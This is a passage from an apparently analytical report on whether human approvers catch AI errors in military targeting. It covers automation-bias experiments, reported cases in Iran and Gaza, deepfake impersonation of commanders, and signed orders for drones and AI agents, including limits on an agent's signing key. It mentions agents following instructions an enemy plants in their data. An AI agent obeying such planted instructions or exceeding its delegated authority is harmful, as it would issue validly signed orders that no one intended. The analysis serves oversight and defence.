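The gain came entirely from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, separate judgment with a tiebreaker produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than showing people the advice. The tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had answered correctly before seeing the AI's wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

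An approver is there mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, so the tiebreaker is a poor model for approving strikes. It lets a mistaken AI and one mistaken person outvote a person who is right. A two-person rule prevents this because either person can block a strike by refusing. Militaries could therefore have two people judge each request separately and require both to approve, though this would lead them to refuse more sound requests.

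These people were more stubborn than gullible. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Skitka's students, who relied on the aid to know when to act, followed more than half of its wrong instructions. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that people who form a view first are less likely to accept whatever the machine proposes, though they will also reject some good advice.

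Separate judgment was usually more accurate even when the AI explained its answer. Across four of the datasets, 16 versions included explanations, and separate judgment was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. Expert dermatologists did no better when the advice came with an explanation than with the advice alone.

Berger and colleagues combined decisions that people had made individually. Nobody had a partner to rely on, so the results may overstate how much a second person helps.

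In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to a much larger sample, 9,016 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a picture showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct.

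Participants changed 23% of their answers after a suggestion. In the researchers' statistical model, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI changed about 25% of their answers when the suggestion came from an AI, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and also hid the aircraft better, so they do not isolate the effect of time pressure.

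The experiment measured how often people changed their answers, counting a change from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled them. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to accept help. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military personnel because fairly junior personnel would do this work, but trained personnel should be much better than chance at it. Each participant also decided alone, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of a second approver.

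### What a second approver would need

Skill matters at least as much as the number of people. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could compare participants by how well they performed without AI. A tiebreaker from the top third raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points over ordinary AI advice, depending on the first person's skill, while one from the bottom third lowered it by 1 to 3.3 points. The method also did badly at detecting fake hotel reviews, which people on their own judged correctly only 51% of the time. If officers cannot interpret a radar image without the software, a second officer's judgment adds little.

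The experiments therefore support using a second approver who can do the task unaided, has no other work at that moment, expects individual feedback, and records a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first approver's answer. Without these conditions, agreement between two people may even do harm by making a commander more confident. Ben Yaakov cites research showing that people place more trust in predictions based on overlapping information, although such predictions are often less accurate.

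How often the AI is wrong also affects how well people check it. Wrong advice was fairly common in the experiments, making up 23% of Berger's cases, for instance. An approver who sees one bad request in a thousand may be much less alert, because people tend to miss things that they rarely find. Airports counter this by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images that baggage screeners inspect. A military could likewise add known bad requests to the approvers' queue, which would keep them alert and supply the individual feedback. It would have to make sure that none could lead to a real strike, since NORAD's 1979 alarm began when test data reached a live display.

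Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but fatigue would grow over weeks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention, and experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues, who did not run a trial of approvers, argue that long use also erodes the skills needed for supervision, so an approver who was independent in the first month may not be in the twelfth.

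None of these experiments tested two serving officers who had to approve targets proposed by an AI system. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, considered how Apache helicopter crews might benefit from a second pilot, but not how they would check an AI's targets. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined US Army and Navy air defense through case studies, which can show that automation bias occurs but not how much a second person reduces it.

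The laboratory pairs also had no enemy trying to deceive them, and their lives were not at risk. Most were strangers of equal standing, whereas the second approver in a headquarters may be subordinate to the first. In interview studies that Cymek cites, hospital staff said people tended to defer to authority when double-checking drugs, and to neglect the check when time was short.

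## Did human approval catch AI errors in recent wars?

In Gaza and Iran, officers have had to approve real operations that an AI system helped to propose, which none of the experiments tested. The evidence on how well they did this is poor, because most of it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and the governments involved have published very little. Still, a few cases are detailed enough to examine who had to approve, what they could see, and whether requiring their approval stopped the mistake.

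### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. That September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that its author had used AI.

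According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

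The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer knows to be wary of a chatbot's answer, but can't tell from the usual layout that a claim came from a chatbot.

CNN's sources described groups of people who acted on the report but gave no total. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Since commanders, planners, aircrews and a boarding team were involved, the total was probably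 at least in the dozens.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's passage on the discovery of the error. Just before the planned operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN also did not report exactly how the officials discovered the error. Perhaps a safeguard worked because a rule required them to check the sources before an armed boarding, or perhaps they were lucky that one of them had a doubt.

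Human approval has a mixed record at catching errors. Somebody must have authorized the aircraft to take off, and whoever did so missed the error. The number of people involved did not help much either. This was a common-mode failure, and it ended only when somebody examined the material behind the report.

The officials also had time to check, because ships are slow and aircraft can turn around. The Air Force's 1958 "Fail Safe" plan also relied on being able to recall aircraft. If the military had instead fired a missile at the ship, officials might not have discovered the error until after the launch.

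The chatbot reached a wrong conclusion, and the analyst made a second error by passing it on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where it came from. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody outside the military knows what the analyst checked or how much time they had.

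No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), cites public reports, so it does not independently confirm the story.

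CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. If so, the ship incident was unusual mainly in how far the operation got. Schuler adds that military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know how, or whether, it was checked.

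### A thousand targets in a day

The analyst had time to write a report about one ship, but the opening of the war, on February 28, 2026, was much faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the AI model Claude, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The paper puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pentagon data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

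Maven, built by Palantir, analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. It supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The later average of about 340 strikes a day is one every four minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven for the claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds.

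We cannot tell from these figures how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can work in parallel and planners can review targets long before a war starts. Published accounts of the first day also differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that the system generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000. Officers had a reasonable chance to examine the targets if most had been on a list for weeks, but very little chance if the software produced the list that day. The number of reviewers matters just as much, and the Pentagon's strike totals do not include it.

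Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The approver is one of the few people in this process whose job is to slow it down, which is uncomfortable for a junior officer on the first day of a war.

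Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their worry about speed is plausible, but it is a judgment and doesn't measure how well anyone checked.

Approvers may also have little experience with the model they are checking. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release. An officer who has spent several months learning where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next.

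### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157.

In July, 25 senators sent the defense secretary and the head of Central Command a letter summarizing press reports about the Pentagon's unpublished investigation (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). As early as 2019, an analyst had noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database planners used to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Later reporting alleged that the system carried warnings that the intelligence was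 old, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

The 2019 note and the warnings point to two different failures. An approver who looked only at the targeting database could not have seen the note, however careful they were. This failure falls under c in the earlier formula, the chance that a shared input misleads everyone who relies on it. The warnings, however, were available. If approvers saw them and went ahead, the failure was human, because they had enough information to stop or at least delay the strike. It is not clear whether the final approver saw the warnings or whether someone lower down had already dismissed them.

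The munitions controller at Minot likewise never looked at a record that was correct.

The senators' letter does not mention AI, whose role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also cited officials involved in the internal review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them, because overreliance on AI is only one of the four causes listed and the Pentagon has not published the review.

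A human planner using the same database without AI could also have believed that the site was still a naval facility and chosen the same building. But AI may have removed a chance to find the mistake. Erfan writes that the military relied on the targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. An analyst who spends an hour on one site may look at a recent photograph and notice a playground. It is uncertain whether anyone would have done so in this case, since several human reviews had already failed to correct the database.

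The public has no official account of who approved the Iran school strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was an informed opinion from outside the chain of command. The inquiry was still unpublished, and in September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

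Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This could help a good deal with old data, because software can compare the date of every photograph with the date of the planned strike without fatigue, even across hundreds of photographs.

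A program that rereads the same database would not necessarily have saved the school, because it will not find a note stored in a different tool unless somebody has connected the two. And if the reports are right that people ignored warnings, one more warning may be ignored too. A system that does not forward a target until somebody has examined a recent image would be harder to ignore, but it would also hold up sound strikes whenever clouds or a shortage of satellites delayed the image.

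### Lavender

The dispute over Minab is about how much the AI contributed to an error in old records, whereas the reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system designed to identify Hamas targets, is about mistakes in the system's own output. Keating cites the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that in the early days of the Gaza war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

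The magazine's 2024 investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said the check mainly meant confirming that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on whether Lavender chose the targets. They could both be partly true about the checking, because an army's directives can require an independent examination that officers under pressure finish in 20 seconds.

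Suppose the officers' account is accurate and the system lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Checking each person's sex would catch any women among the 100 but hardly any of the men. For the men, c would be close to one, and a second officer making the same check would add almost nothing. To catch those men, the approver would need to see why the system had listed each person and have enough time to judge whether the reasons were sound.

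### Errors that nobody reports

The approvers in these cases seem to have received a finished product (a formatted report, a database entry, a name), while the information that could have exposed the error was elsewhere. As far as anyone has reported, the orders were genuine, so stronger authentication would not have helped. Only one error is known to have been stopped in time, and it was the one where officials went back to the underlying evidence.

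That pattern comes from a very small and badly skewed sample. When an officer rejects a proposed target because it is a tractor, journalists have no story to report. The Chinese ship became news because aircraft had already taken off. A force that catches 99 of 100 bad requests and one that catches 50 might each produce a single public scandal, and they would look the same in newspaper reports.

The known cases also leave out some errors that nobody caught. If a missile destroys the wrong warehouse and kills nobody, the attacker may count it as a success and never learn of the mistake, whereas a strike on a school full of children is much harder to overlook. We therefore can't tell from the known cases what share of AI errors human approvers catch, or whether they catch more than they did when human staff proposed the targets.

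In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analyzed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer there. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change over the same period. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of human approval from other factors.

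Better evidence would have to come from the militaries. They would need to record how many AI-proposed targets the approvers rejected and why, and investigate a random sample of the approved ones, including strikes that nobody had complained about. The three senators asked the inspectors general to find out whether other significant AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed. The answer could add to the list of known failures, but it would still leave out the bad targets that approvers rejected.

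## Can orders be authenticated when voices, video and messages can be faked?

In the AI errors reported from Gaza and Iran, the orders to strike were apparently genuine. But an enemy with software that imitates voices and faces can also try to fake an order. Units can defend themselves well against this by checking for a secret that an impostor would not have, instead of trying to recognize their commander. The calls, meetings and reports that lead up to an order are harder to protect, because people still tend to judge them by sight and sound.

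Software can now use recordings to imitate a commander's face, voice and manner, which are what people rely on when they accept an order by recognition. Verification means checking that the sender holds a secret, which no recording of the commander's face or voice will reveal. This method is older than computers. *Nuclear Command and Control* compares the one-time codes on nuclear orders to the "test keys" that protected money transfers by telegraph, where the clerk had no voice or face to go by.

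### A signed order

Nuclear crews check an order against secrets that they and the sender both hold. This method would work badly for thousands of drones, because an enemy who extracted a secret from one captured drone could forge orders to every other drone that used the same secret.

A digital signature avoids the problem by using two related keys. The commander's signing device holds a private key, which creates signatures. Every drone carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its key to forge orders. Technicians install the public key before the drone leaves its base.

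Suppose a commander sends "Group 4: hold fire until 1800. Order 212." With RSA, an older signature method, and absurdly small numbers, the steps are:

1. The signing device reduces the message to a short number, called a digest, which should change if anyone alters the message. Say the digest is 5.
2. The device applies the private key, 7. It raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. This is the signature.
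3. The commander's radio sends the message and the signature together.
4. The drone works out the digest of the message it received, and gets 5.
5. The drone applies the public key, the pair of numbers 3 and 33. It raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the digest, so the drone accepts the order.

If an enemy changes "hold fire" to "open fire", the digest might become 8, and the signature 14 no longer matches. Creating a new signature requires the private key. Anyone could work out the key in this example, because it follows from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a useful time. A large quantum computer could, so governments are moving to other signature methods, in which the sender still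 signs with a private key and the receiver still checks with a public one.

The signature on order 212 would still be valid tomorrow, so an enemy could record the order and send it again. To prevent this, each drone stores the highest order number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher. The counter doesn't stop an enemy who records order 213, blocks it from reaching the drone, and delivers it six hours later, when the order is still new to the drone but the situation has changed. An expiry time inside the signed message prevents this if the drone has a reliable clock. Many systems take their time from satellite navigation signals, which enemies can jam or imitate, so a sensible design uses both the counter and the clock.

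### Challenge and reply

A soldier with a voice radio can't calculate a digital signature by hand, so two stations can share a printed table of random letters that changes on a schedule. Suppose a caller claiming to be from brigade headquarters tells an artillery battery to stop firing. The battery's operator picks a row and a column at random and says, "Authenticate K, R." The caller finds the letter where row K meets column R, say T, and reads it out. An impostor without the table has a 1 in 26 chance of guessing it, or 1 in 676 if the reply has two letters. The operator must not use K, R again, because anyone listening now knows the answer. Headquarters should also challenge the battery before telling it anything secret.

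Longer replies would be harder to guess, but people can only handle replies up to a certain length. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the US weapons laboratories found that passwords of more than twelve digits were unusable in battlefield conditions.

A correct reply to a challenge also doesn't authenticate the words that follow it. An enemy could cut in afterward with a cloned voice, or relay the challenge to a real station and pass back its answer. Codes that depend on the content of the order reduce this risk, which is one reason to prefer digital signatures wherever the unit has a computer.

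Synthetic media do not help an impostor with either method, because the impostor still has to supply the right signature or letter. But a convincing imitation of the general's voice may persuade the person receiving the order to skip the check.

### A call that bypassed the procedure

An impersonator got through to Pakistan's president in 2008, apparently without using AI. On November 28, two days after the terrorist attacks on Mumbai began, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari and threatened military action. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the president's staff were supposed to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then call back. Because of the tension, they put the caller straight through. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition.

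The same caller tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American checks stopped the call. When Rice telephoned the real minister in the middle of the night, he denied having spoken to Zardari.

Caller ID was a poor check on the hoax call, and asking the ministry could also have misled. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call had come from a verified number at the Indian ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), while Indian officials hinted that somebody had manipulated the caller ID. The Express Tribune's *Mumbai attacks* reports a leaked US cable in which a senior Indian official told American diplomats, three days after the hoax, that the Indian minister had made the call. A call-back therefore has to go to a number the office already holds, and reach the supposed caller or someone who knows what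 that person did.

### Impersonated leaders

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) describes a head stuck crudely onto a pale, motionless body. The government had already warned soldiers not to believe such a message, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. Hackers also put the false surrender message into a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The message may have been more believable on a real broadcaster's screen than in the video.

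Hetzner and Kahn thought at the time that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. Publicly available software has since made this much easier. In 2025 somebody put a cloned voice into a real video of Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander. Ukrinform's *Russia spreads fake news about Ukrainian commander Andrii Biletskyi* cites as evidence his unnatural facial expressions, a detection service that rated 99% of the audio as artificial, and the original video, in which he never said the faked words. The original video is the strongest evidence because it would have exposed even a flawless fake.

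In June 2025 an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and left voice and text messages for at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). An official quoted by Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", but did not explain what had exposed them. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, but it does not prove that an account in Rubio's name belongs to him.

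Earlier that year, someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted politicians and executives, in some cases with a voice that sounded like hers. The calls did not come from Wiles's number, though the impostor seemed to have got hold of her contacts. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces such activity to 2023.

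Criminals have had more success with faked conference calls. An employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video meeting with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other executives. A security specialist quoted in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) said the employee was the only real person on the call. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that another victim lost US$3.8 million in a scam that included a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore.

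On a call like Arup's, each familiar face makes the others seem genuine, though one forger may control them all. In a military headquarters, such a call could present an approver with a fake second approver. A fake adviser could also join a leader's call before any formal order exists and influence a genuine order, even a nuclear one. To guard against this, participants can use only authenticated devices to join, and each approver can sign the exact text of the order after the meeting.

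A request to confirm an order needs the same care as the order itself. An officer who doubts a signed order and telephones to check it is relying on recognizing a voice, which could be faked. The right rule for orders to cancel depends on what the unit is doing. Units might reasonably obey a shouted "cease fire" without authentication, because stopping is usually the safer mistake, but an enemy could fake that order to silence an air defense battery a minute before a raid.

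### Faked evidence and genuine orders

The best-documented battlefield fakes of 2026 are false reports of success. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), counted at least 35 videos between June and August that it suspected Russian sources had altered with AI. Most showed soldiers holding flags in places that Russia had not captured. Some had visible errors, such as a soldier with impossible proportions who suddenly vanished and a flag that melted into a roof. Checking the location often didn't expose the fake, because the background was genuine footage of the settlement.

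The consequences for Russian troops are less certain. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026), a Finnish news article, relays the account of one Russian military blogger. In the blogger's account, a drone operator films the target area, and software adds a soldier waving a flag. The battalion sends the clip to the regiment, whose commander passes it up without knowing it is fake. Headquarters then plans as if its troops held the ground, and sends soldiers into Ukrainian fire.

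The institute thinks some units may be using such videos to convince their superiors they have met deadlines, but other videos may be aimed at the public. It also relays a report that a Russian general dismissed a regiment commander and a battalion commander after one of the videos appeared. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) describes another reported dismissal, in a different group of forces. Neither report has official confirmation.

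If the blogger is right, signatures on the messages would not have saved anyone, because a real battalion reported to a real regiment and headquarters gave a genuine order. They would only have made it easier to find out afterward who had lied.

An enemy can also deceive a force by sending messages for it to intercept. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls a night in January 2025 at a command post near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Maurin's side did not know who held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to check, apparently with a prisoner. Their movement revealed that the Russians held the position.

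Maurin used an ordinary human voice, not AI. The Russians were eavesdropping, so they could not ask the caller for a code. Software that feeds intercepted calls into a target list has the same weakness, and synthetic voices would let an enemy produce fake calls in bulk. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says the effect on automated systems is a proposal that nobody has demonstrated.

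### Detecting fakes or proving origin

Detection means looking for signs that somebody altered or generated a recording, while proof of origin means checking whether a known person or device produced it. The Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert* recommends both, telling residents to listen for glitches in the voice and to agree on a family "safe word". As the software improves, fakes will have fewer glitches, but a caller will still need to know the safe word.

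Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of the 35 Russian videos as highly likely to have been altered, but it sometimes missed changes that a trained observer could plainly see. Nobody has established how many of the 35 were fake or how many other fakes went unnoticed, so this isn't an accuracy rate. The institute also finds that suspect footage increasingly gets past these tools. Forgers can buy the same tools and keep changing a clip until it passes.

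Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, and the detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It will catch 18 fakes and miss two, but it will also flag 49 genuine clips, so only about a quarter of its warnings will be right. Such a detector may help an analyst decide which clips to examine first, but it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an order.

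| Method | What a good result establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for visible or audible flaws | Somebody probably altered the recording | Better software leaves fewer flaws |
| Detection software | The recording resembles known fakes | The forger tests the clip against the same software |
| Media signed by the camera | A known device recorded this, and nobody has changed it since | Staged scenes; stolen camera keys |
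| Call-back to a number already on file | The person or office at that number confirms the message | A diverted line; somebody who answers without knowing |
| Code word | The speaker knows an agreed secret | Eavesdroppers, once somebody has used it; insiders |

People sometimes improvise a question to check a caller's identity. In 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari stopped a voice-clone attack this way, according to IT Pro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. But an impostor who has read the right emails might know the answer, so a prearranged, single-use code is safer.

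Signed media could have helped with the flag videos. A camera with its own private key signs each recording as it is made, and adding a soldier later would break the signature. Ordinary editing also breaks the signature unless the editing software adds its own record. But since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have also been slipping into settlements and raising real flags to give the impression that Russia controlled the settlements, and a camera would give that footage a valid signature.

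Proof of origin is therefore strongest for what a force's own people and machines send. Most evidence about an enemy comes from the enemy, bystanders or social media, and will have no signature the force can trust. For that evidence, analysts have to rely on detecting fakes and, above all, on corroboration from a source the same forger could not have reached.

### Who holds the key

A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key. It doesn't show that the right person did, or that they meant to.

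If someone steals a key used to sign orders, headquarters must tell every unit to stop accepting it, and a unit out of contact won't get the message. Keys that expire after a day limit the damage but must be renewed often. An insider who misuses a lawful key is harder to stop. Receivers can reject orders beyond that person's authority, or require signatures from several people, but an abusive order that meets these rules will still be accepted.

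A compromised computer can show the commander one order while sending another to the signing device. A separate device with its own small screen and very little software makes this harder, as long as the commander reads the device's screen.

AI agents complicate custody of the keys. The lead machine in Torges's example turns one command into many smaller orders for its swarm. If it issued 300 an hour, a human signing each one would have 12 seconds to read it. Militaries will probably let the machine sign instead.

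A machine that sends orders to drones on a commander's behalf should have its own key and a certificate, signed by the commander, that lists which drones it may direct, where, for what purpose and until when. The drones check the machine's signature, the commander's signature on the certificate, and the limits. If the certificate allows only reconnaissance until 1800, the drones will reject a strike order that the machine signs at 1700, even though its signature is correct. Giving the machine the commander's own key is the worst option, because the drones then can't distinguish an order that the commander read from one that the machine produced without anyone seeing it.

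A separate chip can hold the machine's key and sign orders on request, up to a set number per minute, so the machine doesn't need to be able to read or copy the key. If the commander cuts off access to the chip, the machine can no longer issue valid orders.

These limits reduce the harm that a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they don't ensure that it interprets its orders correctly. If it misreads the objective or follows instructions an enemy planted in its data, the orders it issues will still carry valid signatures. Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, has warned that hostile AI agents could quietly change information in military databases, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026). Each of the machine's orders should therefore include the number of the human order it is meant to carry out, so that someone can compare the two.

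### When a genuine order fails the check

Authentication gives an enemy another way to stop a force from acting. If jamming garbles one character of a signed order, the check fails, as it would for a forgery. Error-correcting codes and repetition help, but they make the message longer. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, or about 10 seconds to send at 50 bits per second. A signature under one of the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers takes at least 2,420 bytes, or about six and a half minutes.

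A unit that receives an order it can't authenticate has to weigh the risk of obeying a forgery against the risk of ignoring a genuine order. If obeying a forged attack order would do 20 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one, the unit should obey only if the chance of forgery is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, as they might be for an order to move camp, it could obey if the chance of forgery is below 50%.

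However, the unit can't treat that chance as fixed, because an enemy who knows that units accept a familiar voice when their data link fails will jam the link and then call with a cloned voice. Jamming is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of an unauthenticated order, even though that is when the unit most needs instructions.

Software may not solve the problem of faked orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants suggested that AI could verify identities and signals, and might eventually allow forces to operate when communications fail. But an AI that accepts an order because the voice or phrasing seems right is still relying on recognizing the commander, with all the weaknesses of a human listener.

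Letting a cut-off unit use its own judgment has risks too. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. From the late 1970s, American planners also worried about the opposite failure, in which the arsenal survived a Soviet strike but nobody was left to authorize its use.

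For conventional forces, commanders can decide before each mission what the force should do if valid orders stop arriving. A swarm flying deep into enemy territory might turn back when its last valid order expires, as the Strategic Air Command's bombers were to do without a "go" word. Drones defending a city against missiles might keep firing at anything that matches a signed description, within a signed area, until a later deadline. Wider limits leave the force more capable when the enemy jams its radios, but they also let it do more harm by mistake before anyone can stop it.

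## What do laws and official policies require?

Governments have written rules about the part people must play in using force, though commanders mostly decide how a unit should treat a doubtful order. A rule may require one person to act before a weapon fires, or more than one. It may also require that those people have independent information, so that one faulty report can't mislead them all. American and British rules generally call for human judgment, but none is known to require a second person to approve a conventional strike, or to require approvers to consult sources other than the AI that proposed the target.

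### Nuclear weapons

Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, sets a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the main sentence, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The sentence covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

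The section therefore protects the authentication of orders as well as the role of the people who carry them out. A system that accepted a launch order because the voice sounded like the president's would go against it. But the section uses the word "should", which is weak for a safeguard, and sets no test or penalty. It also protects human action only in carrying out the president's decision, not in gathering the information behind it. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while humans keep the final authorization. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system's output indicated that missiles were on their way, the launch would still comply as long as people carried it out.

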